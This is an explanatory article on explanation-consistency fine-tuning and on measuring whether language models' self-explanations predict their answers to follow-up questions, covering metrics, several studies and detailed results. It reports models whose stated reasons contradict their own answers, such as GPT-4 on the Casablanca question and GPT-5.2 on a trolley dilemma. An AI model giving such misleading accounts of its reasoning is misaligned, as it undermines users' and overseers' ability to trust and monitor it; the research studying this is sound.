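# Explanation-consistency fine-tuning: training language models to give explanations that match their answers to follow-up questions

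## What does it mean for an explanation to agree with a model's other answers?

A large language model is a program that developers train on a very large body of text to continue a passage piece by piece, and then train further to answer questions. When a user asks for a reason as well as an answer, the model generates a self-explanation, which is text that accounts for its own answer. The self-explanation can come before the answer, as step-by-step reasoning (a chain of thought), or after it, as a post-hoc explanation. In both cases the model generates it like any other text, and nothing in that process forces it to fit the model's later answers.

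*Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a medical case. A user asks a model whether profound hypotension (very low blood pressure) can cause myocardial ischaemic events, and the model answers yes. Its explanation defines hypotension as a systolic pressure below 90 mmHg and ischaemia as a lack of oxygen to the heart muscle, and adds that the heart muscle needs at least 20 mmHg to work properly. The user then asks about a patient whose systolic pressure is 50 mmHg. Because 50 is well below 90, the user expects another yes, but the model answers no.

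The example is ambiguous. Fifty is also well above twenty, so a reader who focused on the last part of the explanation could defend the "no". Much of the difficulty in measuring consistency is deciding what an explanation implies about the model's other answers, which any measurement requires.

Attempts to fix the mismatch use two kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect questions with finished answers and adjust the model's internal numbers to make those answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own outputs, a scoring rule gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Chen, Singh and their co-authors propose explanation-consistency fine-tuning, or EC-finetuning, a supervised method in which the model learns from synthetic answers to follow-up questions, written to agree with an earlier explanation.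 It uses no reward and does not train on the answers the model itself would have given to those questions. Methods from 2026 collect the model's own answers and reward explanations that predict them.

### Counting the matches

The measuring instrument is older than the training method, and the two papers share a lead author. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, proposed to judge explanations by their counterfactual simulatability: how well an explanation lets a reader predict the model's answers on other inputs. A model M first answers an initial question x and explains its answer. A language model then reads the exchange and writes follow-up questions, also called counterfactual inputs, whose answers a reader should be able to guess from the explanation. Next comes the simulator, a person or another language model, who reads the initial question, the answer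 and the explanation, and predicts what M will answer to each follow-up question x′. Write h(x′) for that prediction. Sometimes the explanation has no bearing on x′, and then the simulator returns "cannot tell", which the paper writes as h(x′) = ⊥. Those follow-up questions drop out. Let S be the set that remains, and M(x′) the answer that the model in fact gives. Then:

precision = (number of x′ in S for which h(x′) = M(x′)) ÷ (number of x′ in S)

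Explanation consistency, the quantity that EC-finetuning tries to raise, is this same precision under another name. A second measure, generality, captures how varied the questions are that the explanation lets a reader answer:

generality = 1 − (average similarity α(x′, x″) over all pairs of different questions in S)

Chen and his co-authors tried three versions of α. The simplest, Jaccard similarity, removes very common words, then divides the number of words two questions share by the number of distinct words across both.

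Suppose a model answers yes to "Can sparrows fly?", explains that all birds can fly, and is then asked ten follow-up questions. Eight ask whether robins, owls, gulls, crows, pigeons, eagles, penguins and ostriches can fly. The other two ask whether bats can fly and whether sparrows eat seeds, which the explanation doesn't answer. The simulator returns "yes" for the eight birds and "cannot tell" for the other two questions. The model answers yes for six of the birds and no for penguins and ostriches, so precision is 6/8, or 0.75. (It would be 0.6 if the two unanswerable questions counted as misses.) Without "can", any two questions of the form "Can robins fly?" and "Can owls fly?" share one of three distinct words, so the average similarity is 1/3 and generality is about 0.67.

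In both mismatches, the model's answer about birds was correct. Precision doesn't measure truth, so the model could get a perfect score either by explaining that birds can fly, except for flightless kinds such as penguins and ostriches, or by answering that penguins fly.

The result depends on h, and people don't agree about h without instructions. In one example from the 2023 paper, a model explains that monkeys live about 20 years and humans about 80, so a monkey would not outlive a human. Annotators disagreed about whether this lets a reader predict the model's answer to "Can turtles outlive sharks?" Some thought it did, since the model evidently compares lifespans; others pointed out that the explanation gives no lifespan for either animal. Chen and colleagues therefore told annotators to treat the task as logical entailment. The simulator has to stick to the explanation, even if it is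 false, and may fill gaps only with ordinary human knowledge. If a model explains that omnivores can use chopsticks, the simulator should predict a "yes" for pigs, because pigs are omnivores. A model that wrongly treats pigs as herbivores would lose a point under this rule, even though its answer is consistent with its own explanation. The researchers accepted this flaw because checking what a model believes about every follow-up question would take too long.

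### What the 2023 measurements found

The study tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then among the leading models, on two tasks. StrategyQA is a set of yes/no questions that require several steps of factual reasoning, such as whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca. The Stanford Human Preference data asks which of two replies to a post people found more helpful. Each explanation got ten follow-up questions on StrategyQA and six on the preference data. On StrategyQA, human simulators could predict an answer for only about 59% of the follow-ups, so the "cannot tell" case is common.

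Annotators had to pass an entrance test, and three of them judged each follow-up question. Their agreement on StrategyQA, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.50. GPT-4's agreement with the humans was 0.49, and GPT-3.5's was 0.34. On the preference task, kappa was only 0.27 among the humans and 0.30 between the humans and GPT-4. The researchers kept human simulators for StrategyQA and used GPT-4 for the preference task. Most later work uses language models as simulators, and this comparison is a large part of the justification, though a kappa of 0.27 between humans is a weak standard for GPT-4 to match.

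To check that precision measures something, the team forced a model to explain the answer it had not chosen, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. For ordinary explanations on StrategyQA, precision was 76.8–77.3% for GPT-3.5 and 81.1–83.9% for GPT-4; on the preference task, it was 85.2–86.3% and 91.5–93.0%, respectively. Both tasks have two possible answers, so random guessing would score 50%. Whether the reasoning came before or after the answer made no clear difference, which surprised the researchers because they had expected a chain of thought to reveal more about the answer that follows from it.

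They also asked people to rate each explanation's plausibility, meaning how factually correct and coherent they found it. Plausibility was almost uncorrelated with precision (0.012), whereas two annotators' plausibility ratings of the same explanations correlated at 0.388. The Casablanca question shows how a plausible explanation can fail to match a model's other answers. GPT-4 sensibly explained that a BLT would be hard to find because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people seldom eat pork, but then answered that pork belly would not be hard to find. This suggests that rewarding a model for explanations people like won't necessarily produce explanations that predict its other answers.

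Models newer than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 make the same kind of mistake. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car kills four men if it continues straight and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of taking no active measures when the numbers are equal. With the sexes swapped, it chose to swerve, which contradicts that principle.

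### What the explanation adds

Precision doesn't measure whether an explanation improves a simulator's predictions. In the sparrow example, a simulator who knows a little about birds might predict seven of the eight answers correctly without seeing the explanation. After reading that all birds can fly, the same simulator predicts only six correctly. The explanation has a precision of 0.75 even though it makes the simulator's predictions worse.

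Mayne and colleagues close the gap by running the simulator twice. It first sees the initial question, the model's answer and the follow-up question, and then sees the same material with the explanation added. Call its accuracy a₀ without the explanation and a₁ with it. The difference a₁ − a₀ is the simulatability gain. Since a simulator that already scores 90% can gain at most ten points, they divide by the room for improvement and call the result Normalized Simulatability Gain:

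NSG = (a₁ − a₀) ÷ (1 − a₀)

A value of 1 means that the explanation removes every prediction error, 0 means that it makes no difference, and a negative value means that it misleads. For GPT-5.2, simulators correctly predicted 72.50% of the answers without explanations and 82.05% with them. The gain is 9.55 points out of a possible 27.50, so NSG is about 0.347, which means that explanations removed roughly a third of the errors. The sparrow explanation scores (0.75 − 0.875) ÷ 0.125 = −1 because of one extra mistake among eight questions. Mayne's team acknowledge that when a₀ is high, the denominator is small, so small changes in accuracy can change NSG a lot.

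NSG ranged from 11% to 37% across 18 models, with the smallest model, Qwen 3 0.6B, scoring lowest. Even a perfectly informative explanation might not reach 100%, because a model may answer the same question differently on different tries. For Qwen3-32B, the estimated ceiling is 77.8% and the measured NSG is 35.6%, so randomness explains only part of the shortfall.

Some of the measured gain also depends on the simulator that reads the explanation. With explanations, one of the study's five simulators, also Qwen3-32B, went from 65.0% to 76.9% accuracy, while Gemini 3 Flash went from 79.4% to 84.2%. The difference remains after normalizing, with gains of about 34% and 23% of the maximum possible improvement. Explanations helped partly by making simulators less likely to predict changes of answer that did not happen. When the model kept its answer, simulators without explanations wrongly predicted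 a change in 17% to 39% of cases, depending on the simulator, and explanations reduced this to between 12% and 20%.

### Which follow-up questions, and which task

Neither measure specifies which follow-up questions to ask, and that choice can affect the result more than the explanations do. Mayne's team object to some of the follow-ups in the 2023 study. In one, the model's explanation gives the weight of a bee hummingbird as two grams and a pea as one gram, and the follow-up asks whether a pea could balance a dollar bill. To predict the answer, a simulator needs the model's estimate of a dollar bill's weight, which the explanation doesn't include. The team's own follow-ups come from real tables of data. For example, they might pair two patients whose records differ in at most two features, so that the second case is realistic and close to the first. Results still varied widely by subject.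 Averaged over all models, NSG was 42.8% on a diabetes dataset and 6.0% on moral dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested the effect of changing the follow-up questions while keeping the explanations fixed. They built seven sets of follow-up questions for the same StrategyQA items. Language models wrote three of the sets freely, as in 2023. The other four sets apply controlled edits drawn from pragmatics, the study of how people use language in context. Twenty-eight volunteers then predicted GPT-4's answers, first without its explanation and then with it. The table gives the share they predicted correctly, with 100 judgments per row.

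| How the follow-up question arose | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 wrote it | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4 wrote it | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.3 wrote it | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| An "if" clause overturns an assumption | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| One or two supporting facts added | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Key term swapped for a related one | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Quantity word changed ("all" to "some") | 0.82 | 0.84 |

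Accuracy ranged from 0.36 to 0.82 depending on the kind of question. Explanations never changed it by more than 0.06, and overall accuracy rose from 0.614 to 0.634, or roughly fifteen more correct predictions in seven hundred. Participants' confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale of one to five, and this mismatch is probably the study's most worrying result. Some participants abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail that was irrelevant to the follow-up question. With 28 volunteers and 50 initial questions, the study is too small to tell us much about small effects, but it gives little sign that explanations made people much better at prediction.

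Language models acting as simulators appeared to benefit far more. Average accuracy rose by about 30 points for the weaker model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and by about 15 for the stronger, GPT-4.1. Much of this gain comes from the "cannot tell" option. The volunteers had to guess every time, but the models could decline, and Hong and Roth count declining as an error. In one typical condition, GPT-3.5 Turbo made a prediction on 57% of follow-ups without the explanation and 91% with it, and its accuracy rose from 0.48 to 0.81. On the questions where it made a prediction, accuracy rose only from 0.84 to 0.88, so the explanation mostly made the simulator guess more often. Under the 2023 definition of precision, which leaves out questions where the simulator declines, the change would have been much smaller. Model and human predictions also matched only about 60% of the time on these yes/no questions, less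 often than the 2023 agreement figures would suggest.

In a later paper, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) switched to reading comprehension, with a second question about the same passage as the follow-up. Post-hoc explanations raised a simulator's exact-match accuracy by 3 to 4 points and chains of thought raised it by 18 to 24, whereas the 2023 study had found no clear difference between the two. But most of the help from chains of thought was general information about the passage, which could be used to predict any competent model's answers. When the simulator used Llama 3's reasoning to predict other models' answers, it still gained 18 points on average, compared with 24 when it predicted Llama 3's own.

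When a model writes free text, there is no single answer to predict. A reader who learns that a summary will include the key event can narrow down the possible summaries but cannot guess the wording. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore splits each explanation into small units of information. A follow-up input counts as answerable only if it contains every relevant unit, and precision is the share of units that appear in the model's new output. For GPT-4 Turbo's news summaries, human annotators found a precision of 0.81 for chain-of-thought explanations and 0.89 for post-hoc ones. For replies to patients' medical questions, precision was 0.51 and 0.59. Generality was also lower for the medical replies, at 0.20 to 0.26, compared with roughly 0.5 for the news summaries.

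Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that models describe skills, such as summarizing, better than they describe decisions based on stored knowledge. That may be right, but the comparison is uneven. Their prompt told the model to keep its summary explanations abstract, and a competent summary will almost always mention the article's key event, so a reader could have predicted that without an explanation. The study did not test how well readers predict without explanations. The measurement also worked badly for the medical task. GPT-4 Turbo split only 57% of the explanations into units correctly, against 96% for news, and only 52 of its 90 follow-up inputs were answerable. A small change in symptoms can also rightly change the advice, so an answer that doesn't match the earlier explanation may still be correct.

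### Consistency, plausibility and faithfulness

Precision, or explanation consistency, concerns only whether an explanation agrees with the model's other answers. Readers can easily confuse it with two other properties.

An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing. The Casablanca explanation is plausible but inconsistent. In an example that the 2023 researchers wrote for their simulators, a robot explains that an elephant could not easily defeat a macaque because an elephant weighs about one pound. This explanation is implausible, but the robot is consistent if it then answers that an elephant cannot defeat a tiger. *Self-CTRL* (2026), a reinforcement-learning paper, makes a related point about safety. It describes a hypothetical model which explains that it refuses a request if and only if the request contains the word "bomb". That is a poor rule, but an accurate statement of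 it would still be useful to anyone monitoring the model, because it would show which harmless requests the model will refuse and which harmful ones it will let through.

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer, but a faithful explanation can still be useless to a reader. As Chen and colleagues point out, the full list of a model's internal weights is faithful by definition, yet no human could predict an answer from it. Papers differ on how closely faithfulness and simulatability are related. The 2023 paper calls simulatability a special case of faithfulness in which a human must make the predictions. The EC-finetuning paper, with the same lead author, lists consistency, plausibility and faithfulness as three separate measures, while Mayne's team use the gain in prediction as their test of faithfulness. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this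 change your answer?*, are the most cautious and treat an explanation only as a claim about behavior. In their example, the model Gemma 3 misstates the range of a small random-number function in 26 of 30 tries, and the proposed explanation is that the parameter names "max" and "min" mislead it. After the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared once in 30 tries. The experiment shows that the names affect the model's answers, but not what computation inside the model makes them matter.

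## How does explanation-consistency fine-tuning make its training data?

EC-finetuning sets faithfulness aside and aims only at agreement between a model's explanations and its answers. The fine-tuning step is ordinary. The new part is the data, which two large language models write from questions that already have an explanation. In the main experiment of Chen and colleagues, GPT-4 writes follow-up questions and Claude-2, a 2023 model from Anthropic, answers them. The model that learns from the result is LLaMA-2 13B, a model from Meta with 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Write x for an initial question and e for its explanation. The procedure is then:

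1. Take a pair (x, e) from a question-answering dataset.
2. GPT-4 reads x and e, and writes follow-up questions that a reader could answer from them.
3. Claude-2 reads x, e and one follow-up question x′, and writes a new explanation e′ and an answer a′ that agree with e.
4. The triple (x′, e′, a′) becomes a training example. It doesn't include x or e.
5. LLaMA-2 learns to write e′ and a′ when it receives x′ alone.

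If x is the sparrow question and e is "all birds can fly", GPT-4 might write "Can penguins fly?", and Claude-2 would answer that all birds can fly, so penguins can fly. LLaMA-2 then trains on the penguin question and this answer, with no mention of sparrows.

Chen and colleagues describe the procedure as augmenting the examples in a dataset. They don't say who or what wrote the initial explanations, or whether the initial questions also stay in the training set as separate examples. Both details affect what the method teaches.

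### Ten questions from one explanation

The two prompts for StrategyQA are in the paper's appendix. Each has an instruction, followed by several worked examples and the new item. Chen and colleagues took each dataset's worked examples from that dataset, so the medical datasets have their own. The prompts use the term "starter question" for the initial question and "starter QA" for the question together with its explanation.

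The prompt for GPT-4 contains seven worked examples. In one, the starter question is whether psychiatric patients are welcome in the United States Air Force, and the explanation is that the Air Force is a branch of the US military, which doesn't allow psychiatric patients to join. The follow-up question is about the Army, and the example concludes that the answer is no because the Army is also a branch of the military. The answers in the examples are meant to show what it means for a question to be answerable from an explanation. The prompt then gives a new starter question, on whether mixed martial arts derives entirely from the games in the Roman Colosseum, along with five facts about the two. GPT-4 has to write ten yes-or-no questions without answers.

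Each follow-up question must also make sense without the starter question, because LLaMA-2 will receive it alone. A question like "Would that be true of the Army too?" would be useless as training data.

In five of the seven examples, the subject is placed in a category in the explanation, and the follow-up question is about another member of that category. For example, the follow-up switches from the Palace of Westminster to the White House (both are buildings), or from *Scary Movie* to *Superbad* (both are comedies). The other two examples compare quantities. One explanation gives the length of *Swan Lake* as 45 minutes and of heart surgery as three to six hours, and the follow-up question is whether someone could watch the ballet twice before the surgery ends. None of the seven follow-up questions is about something outside the explanation's category. If GPT-4 copies this pattern, most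 of the training questions will apply a stated rule to one more case, and few will test cases the rule doesn't cover.

### Answering with the explanation in view

Claude-2 receives the starter question, its explanation and one follow-up question. It must first judge whether this starter material "directly helps choosing a single answer". If not, it ends its reply with "So the answer is unknown." Otherwise it answers yes or no, and explains its reasoning in as much detail as the starter material allows. It must not mention the starter material, but must stick to it even if the reasoning or claims in it are wrong.

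The ban on mentioning the starter material has the same purpose as the rule that questions must stand alone. In the examples for GPT-4, answers begin with phrases such as "We know from the starter QA that buildings cannot tell time." Such a phrase would refer to nothing for LLaMA-2, so Claude-2's prompt gives the same example without the reference: the White House is a building, buildings cannot tell time, so the answer is no.

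Three of the ten worked examples for Claude-2 end in "unknown". In one, the explanation that Marco Rubio is a Christian doesn't settle whether Barack Obama is one. In the other two, the explanation that herbivores don't fight other herbivores doesn't settle whether they fight carnivores, and the claim that citrus trees can grow in Ulaanbaatar doesn't settle whether palm trees can.

The distinction between these cases and the answerable ones is less clear. One answerable example gives the explanation that The Hague is in the Netherlands and that the Netherlands borders the North Sea. It then asks whether Amsterdam is near the North Sea, and the sample answer is yes, because Amsterdam is in the Netherlands. By the same reasoning, Maastricht, in the far south-east of the country, would also be near the sea. The conclusion about Amsterdam is true, but the explanation doesn't entail it, and entailment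 was the standard that Chen and colleagues set for human annotators in 2023. Another answerable example is the pea and the dollar bill that Mayne and colleagues criticized, where the explanation doesn't give the weight of the bill. So Claude-2 learns from the prompt to fill some gaps with its own knowledge and to decline to answer when it meets others.

Claude-2's prompt ends with one of the follow-up questions about mixed martial arts: is the Octagon, the UFC's fighting cage, considerably smaller than the Colosseum? The five facts give crowd sizes for both sports but no dimensions for either structure, so a strict reader would answer "unknown", even though the common-sense answer is yes. The appendix doesn't include Claude-2's answer.

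The "unknown" option looks like a filter. Chen and colleagues don't say what they did with the "unknown" replies, but they probably discarded them. In the worked examples, these replies mention the starter QA, which LLaMA-2 would not see. Training on them would also teach LLaMA-2 to answer "unknown" to answerable questions, such as whether Barack Obama is a Christian.

Neither the 2024 preprint nor the published version reports how many examples remained after filtering. The preprint refers readers to the method's public GitHub repository for worked examples from the medical datasets. Older figures allow a rough estimate for StrategyQA. Ten questions for each of 1,400 training items would make 14,000. In the 2023 study, people could predict an answer from the explanation for 56.1% of the StrategyQA follow-up questions that GPT-4 wrote. At that rate, about 7,900 would remain. But the 2023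 prompts were worded differently, and Claude-2 may commit to an answer more or less often than people do, so the true number could be quite different.

### Pigs and chopsticks

One worked example appears in both prompts and shows what the order to stick to a wrong explanation does. The starter question is whether an Asian black bear can use chopsticks. The explanation contains two claims, that Asian black bears are omnivores and that omnivores can use chopsticks. The first is true and the second is absurd. The follow-up question asks whether pigs can use chopsticks, and the answer that Claude-2 is supposed to imitate is:

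> Pigs are omnivores. Omnivores can use chopsticks. So the answer is yes.

This is valid reasoning from a false premise. Suppose Claude-2 writes such an answer for a real training item. Step 4 then removes the text about the bear, and LLaMA-2 gets the question "Can pigs use chopsticks?" with the text above as the correct response. Nothing in the example marks the claim as someone else's mistake, so LLaMA-2 learns that pigs can use chopsticks because omnivores can.

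The prompts are adapted from the 2023 study, where the same example had a different role. There, the writer of the follow-up question had to guess what a robot would say. The model answer was that the robot had "incorrectly stated" that omnivores can use chopsticks and would make the same mistake about pigs. This was a correct description of the robot's likely behavior. EC-finetuning removes the robot but keeps the conclusion, so the answer now asserts that pigs can use chopsticks.

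The instruction keeps each training example consistent. If Claude-2 answered that pigs cannot use chopsticks, the answer would be true but would contradict the explanation. Chen and colleagues could have avoided this conflict between truth and consistency by discarding false explanations before step 2, but they describe no such check.

A false explanation doesn't always produce a false answer. The rule "buildings cannot tell time" is wrong for the Palace of Westminster, which includes the clock tower known as Big Ben, but it still gives the correct answer, "no", for the White House.

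The pig example makes LLaMA-2 more consistent only if the model explains its answer about bears by saying that omnivores can use chopsticks, either because it already gave that explanation before training or because the bear question is also in the training set. Suppose instead that before training, the model answers that neither bears nor pigs can use chopsticks because neither has suitable hands. Both answers are correct, and they are consistent with each other. If training changes only the answer about pigs, that answer becomes wrong and inconsistent with the answer about bears.

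This is why the source of the initial explanations matters. If people wrote them for the dataset, most are probably true and examples like the one about pigs should be rare, but the new answers then agree with the annotators' explanations, which may differ from LLaMA-2's. If LLaMA-2 wrote them, the new answers agree with claims the model makes, but they also inherit its mistakes. The procedure also checks each answer only against the explanation it came from, so if two initial explanations contradict each other, the training set could contain up to ten examples supporting each.

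### The datasets and the training run

Chen and colleagues use four training datasets, two of which are versions of MedQA, a set of questions from medical exams. The follow-up questions in MedQA-Sim are about diagnosis and treatment, like the originals, while those in MedQA-Diff are about the medical facts behind the originals and so resemble them less. MedMCQA is a collection of multiple-choice medical questions. The sizes below appear to include only the initial questions, not the follow-ups that GPT-4 adds.

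| Dataset | What the questions need | Training | Development | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | General facts and reasoning | 1,400 | 100 | 790 |
| MedQA (both versions) | Medical facts and reasoning | 2,498 | 100 | 600 |
| MedMCQA | Medical facts | 2,500 | 100 | 600 |

About 6,400 initial questions is a small collection, and more than three quarters of them are medical. Seven other datasets serve only for testing.

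The researchers used full-parameter fine-tuning, which can change all 13 billion of the model's parameters, while methods that need less compute change only a small added set. Each update used a batch of 16 examples. AdamW, a standard optimizer, turned errors into parameter changes. The researchers tried learning rates of 0.00001, 0.00003 and 0.0001, which set how far each update moves the parameters. They used four A100 graphics processors.

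To choose among the learning rates, they took the one with the lowest perplexity on the development questions. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a given text. For a text of T tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × sum of log p(token))

where p(token) is the probability that the model gives to each correct token in turn. A perplexity of 4 means that the model does as well as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens at every step. Here the text was the explanation together with the answer. The researchers therefore selected the version of the model that best reproduced held-out explanations and answers, and explanation consistency played no part in the choice.

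The comparison model went through multitask fine-tuning on a direct mixture of the different tasks' data, with no added follow-up questions. Comparing against it shows how much the synthetic examples help as a whole, but not why. They add more training questions, and their explanations were written by Claude-2, a far more capable model than LLaMA-2. Either difference could improve the trained model's answers even if the new explanations didn't agree with the initial ones. A better control would train the comparison model on the same follow-up questions, with answers that Claude-2 wrote without access to the initial explanation. Any remaining difference would then come from the agreement itself. Chen and colleagues don't report such a test.

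### Two writers or one

GPT-4 writes questions that the explanation is meant to answer, and Claude-2 checks whether the explanation answers them. Chen and colleagues say they use a different model for each step because language models that judge text tend to favor their own outputs. If GPT-4 did both, it might label too few of its own questions "unknown", and some questions that the explanation doesn't answer would stay in the data.

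Even with this precaution, training and testing both rely on Claude-2 and GPT-4. Claude-2 is also the simulator when the researchers measure consistency, which is why the appendix labels the answering prompt as a simulation of a human's expectation. GPT-4 also writes the related questions for the test. LLaMA-2 is therefore trained to imitate Claude-2's inferences from explanations, then tested using Claude-2's inferences from LLaMA-2's explanations. Some of any improvement could come from LLaMA-2 picking up Claude-2's habits, such as inferring "near the North Sea" from "in the Netherlands".

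How much this matters depends on whether Claude-2 interprets explanations as people do. Chen and colleagues asked six people and Claude-2 to answer the same 100 follow-up questions, drawn from the seven test datasets. Claude-2 agreed with the people 73.5% of the time, and they agreed with one another 73.8% of the time, so Claude-2 is about as good a stand-in as another person. But any two readers still disagree on roughly one question in four, so a similar share of the "consistent" answers in the training data might look wrong to a given human reader.

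The method doesn't require outside models. The team ran a simplified variant on StrategyQA in which LLaMA-2 13B generates its own synthetic training data, to test whether a fairly small model can improve its own consistency without help from a stronger one. Consistency rose, though by less than in the main experiment, and accuracy fell. The variant removes one rival explanation for the main result, since LLaMA-2 can't learn new medical or historical facts from text it wrote itself.

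In this variant, LLaMA-2 writes the training answers itself, with the initial explanation in its prompt and an instruction to follow that explanation. Without these, it might answer the same question differently. Fine-tuning then trains the model to give such answers without that prompting.

### Imitation without a reward

In both versions of the method, LLaMA-2 learns by imitation. Supervised fine-tuning of this kind normally reduces a single quantity:

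loss = −(sum over training examples of log p(e′, a′ | x′))

Here p(e′, a′ | x′) is the probability LLaMA-2 assigns to the prepared explanation and answer given only the follow-up question. If training raises the probability of the three sentences about pigs from 0.001 to 0.01, that example's contribution to the loss falls from about 6.9 to 4.6. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the sentences are true or on what LLaMA-2 outputs about bears.

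The training data does not depend on what LLaMA-2 would have answered on its own. During training, no one asks the model follow-up questions and scores how well its answers match its earlier explanation. The researchers do this only in the evaluation after training, so those answers do not affect the parameters.

In 2023, Chen and colleagues had already suggested a different design, which would improve simulatability by using self-training or reinforcement learning to maximize the simulator's score. Suppose a model told users that omnivores can use chopsticks, then said that pigs cannot. Under that design, it would earn a low score for the mismatch and could raise the score by changing either statement. EC-finetuning instead gives the model a finished answer about pigs to copy. The 2026 methods that reward explanations for predicting the model's own answers are closer to the 2023 suggestion.

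## How much more consistent did the trained model become?

EC-finetuning raised consistency in 17 of 18 comparisons, mostly by a few percentage points. Chen and colleagues compared two versions of LLaMA-2 13B, one trained with the synthetic follow-ups and one trained on the same datasets without them. They measured each version's explanation consistency, which is the share of follow-up questions that it answers as a reader of its explanation would expect.

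GPT-4 wrote related questions for this test in much the same way as it had for the training data. For seven datasets not used in training, it also wrote exact paraphrases of the initial question. A reader hardly needs the explanation to predict the answer to a paraphrase, since a model that answers yes to a question should do the same when the question is reworded.

| Dataset | Related: comparison model | Related: EC-finetuned | Gain | Rephrased: comparison model | Rephrased: EC-finetuned | Gain |
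|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 76.0 | 83.8 | +7.8 ± 0.9 | – | – | – |
| MedQA-Diff | 60.8 | 73.1 | +12.3 ± 1.5 | – | – | – |
| MedQA-Sim | 62.0 | 65.0 | +3.0 ± 1.7 | – | – | – |
| MedMCQA | 68.2 | 71.3 | +3.1 ± 1.3 | – | – | – |
| Average, training datasets | 66.7 | 73.3 | +6.6 ± 0.7 | – | – | – |
| BoolQ | 72.2 | 75.1 | +2.9 ± 1.4 | 73.9 | 72.3 | −1.6 ± 1.7 |
| Natural Questions | 73.1 | 76.1 | +3.0 ± 1.5 | 74.0 | 74.2 | +0.2 ± 1.6 |
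| MS-Marco | 79.0 | 81.7 | +2.7 ± 1.3 | 72.2 | 77.6 | +5.4 ± 1.7 |
| OpenBookQA | 77.4 | 80.3 | +2.9 ± 1.3 | 74.5 | 74.6 | +0.1 ± 1.6 |
| MMLU-Medical | 73.7 | 77.4 | +3.7 ± 1.3 | 73.9 | 80.0 | +6.1 ± 1.6 |
| PubMedQA | 79.5 | 84.0 | +4.5 ± 1.3 | 70.2 | 81.9 | +11.7 ± 1.8 |
| ARC-Easy | 77.5 | 80.7 | +3.2 ± 1.2 | 77.1 | 79.0 | +1.9 ± 1.6 |
| Average, unseen datasets | 76.1 | 79.4 | +3.3 ± 0.5 | 73.7 | 77.1 | +3.4 ± 0.6 |

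Scores are percentages, and gains are in percentage points. The ± figure is the standard error of the gain, which estimates how much the gain would vary by chance with a different sample of test questions. It combines the standard errors of the two scores, which Chen and colleagues report in their 2024 preprint. For StrategyQA, those errors are 0.7 and 0.6, so the standard error of the gain is √(0.7² + 0.6²), or about 0.9.

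### What the 10.0% and 4.5% mean

The paper's abstract reports improvements of 10.0% on the training datasets and 4.5% on the unseen ones, which are averages of relative gains. Consistency on StrategyQA rose 7.8 points from 76.0, a relative gain of 10.3%, and the other three training datasets gained 20.2%, 4.8% and 4.5%. The figure for unseen datasets combines average relative gains of 4.3% on related questions and 4.7% on paraphrases. On the training datasets, the comparison model gave answers that didn't match its explanations to about 33% of follow-ups, and the EC-finetuned model did so for about 27%, so training removed about a fifth of the mismatches. On related questions from the unseen datasets, it removed about a seventh.

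MedQA-Diff accounts for much of the larger average; the other three training datasets gained an average of 4.6 points. Its follow-up questions resemble the initial ones less than MedQA-Sim's do, so Chen and colleagues take its large gain as a sign that their method also works on less similar follow-ups. They may be right, but a question about a medical fact is also easier to answer from an explanation that states the fact, whereas a question about a new patient usually takes more judgment.

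The trained model scored 83.8 on StrategyQA, close to the 81.1–83.9 that GPT-4 scored in the 2023 study. The comparison is rough because people predicted the answers in the 2023 study, while Claude-2 predicted them here.

### Gains against noise

By convention, researchers start to take a difference seriously when it reaches about two standard errors. Six of the eleven gains on related questions are between 1.8 and 2.3 standard errors, so the evidence from any one of those datasets is thin. Together the results are much more convincing. All eleven scores rose, and the average gain on the unseen datasets is about six times its standard error. (The calculation treats the two models' scores as independent. Both models answered the same initial questions, so the true errors may be a little smaller.)

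Training is partly random, for example in the order the model sees its examples, so a second run would produce a slightly different model. Chen and colleagues report one result per method, and their error estimates don't appear to cover this variation. Hase and Potts (2026) later ran a fuller test in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. They repeated each experiment with five random seeds and calculated significance over both the seeds and the test questions.

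On BoolQ, consistency on paraphrases fell from 73.9 to 72.3, although the paper says that every dataset improved for both kinds of follow-up question. Averaged over both kinds, BoolQ improved by less than one point. The fall on paraphrases is smaller than its standard error, as are the tiny rises on Natural Questions and OpenBookQA, so none of these changes is evidence that training helped or harmed consistency. On paraphrases, only MS-Marco, MMLU-Medical and PubMedQA show a clear improvement.

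### New datasets, familiar subjects

Most of the initial training questions were medical, and the model also improved more on unseen medical datasets than on other unseen datasets. Of the seven unseen datasets, the two medical ones, MMLU-Medical and PubMedQA, gained an average of 4.1 points on related questions, compared with 2.9 for the other five. The gap was wider on paraphrases, at 8.9 points compared with 1.2. So part of the apparent transfer to new datasets is improvement in a subject the model had trained on heavily. ARC-Easy, which covers school science, and OpenBookQA, which needs common sense, are better tests of transfer to other subjects. Both gained about three points on related questions and little or nothing on paraphrases.

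The model had also seen the test format in training. Chen and colleagues converted all seven unseen datasets to yes-or-no questions to make the evaluation cleaner, although several, including ARC-Easy and MMLU, are normally multiple-choice. StrategyQA, one of the training datasets, already has yes-or-no answers. The results therefore don't show whether the gain would hold for questions with four options or free-text answers.

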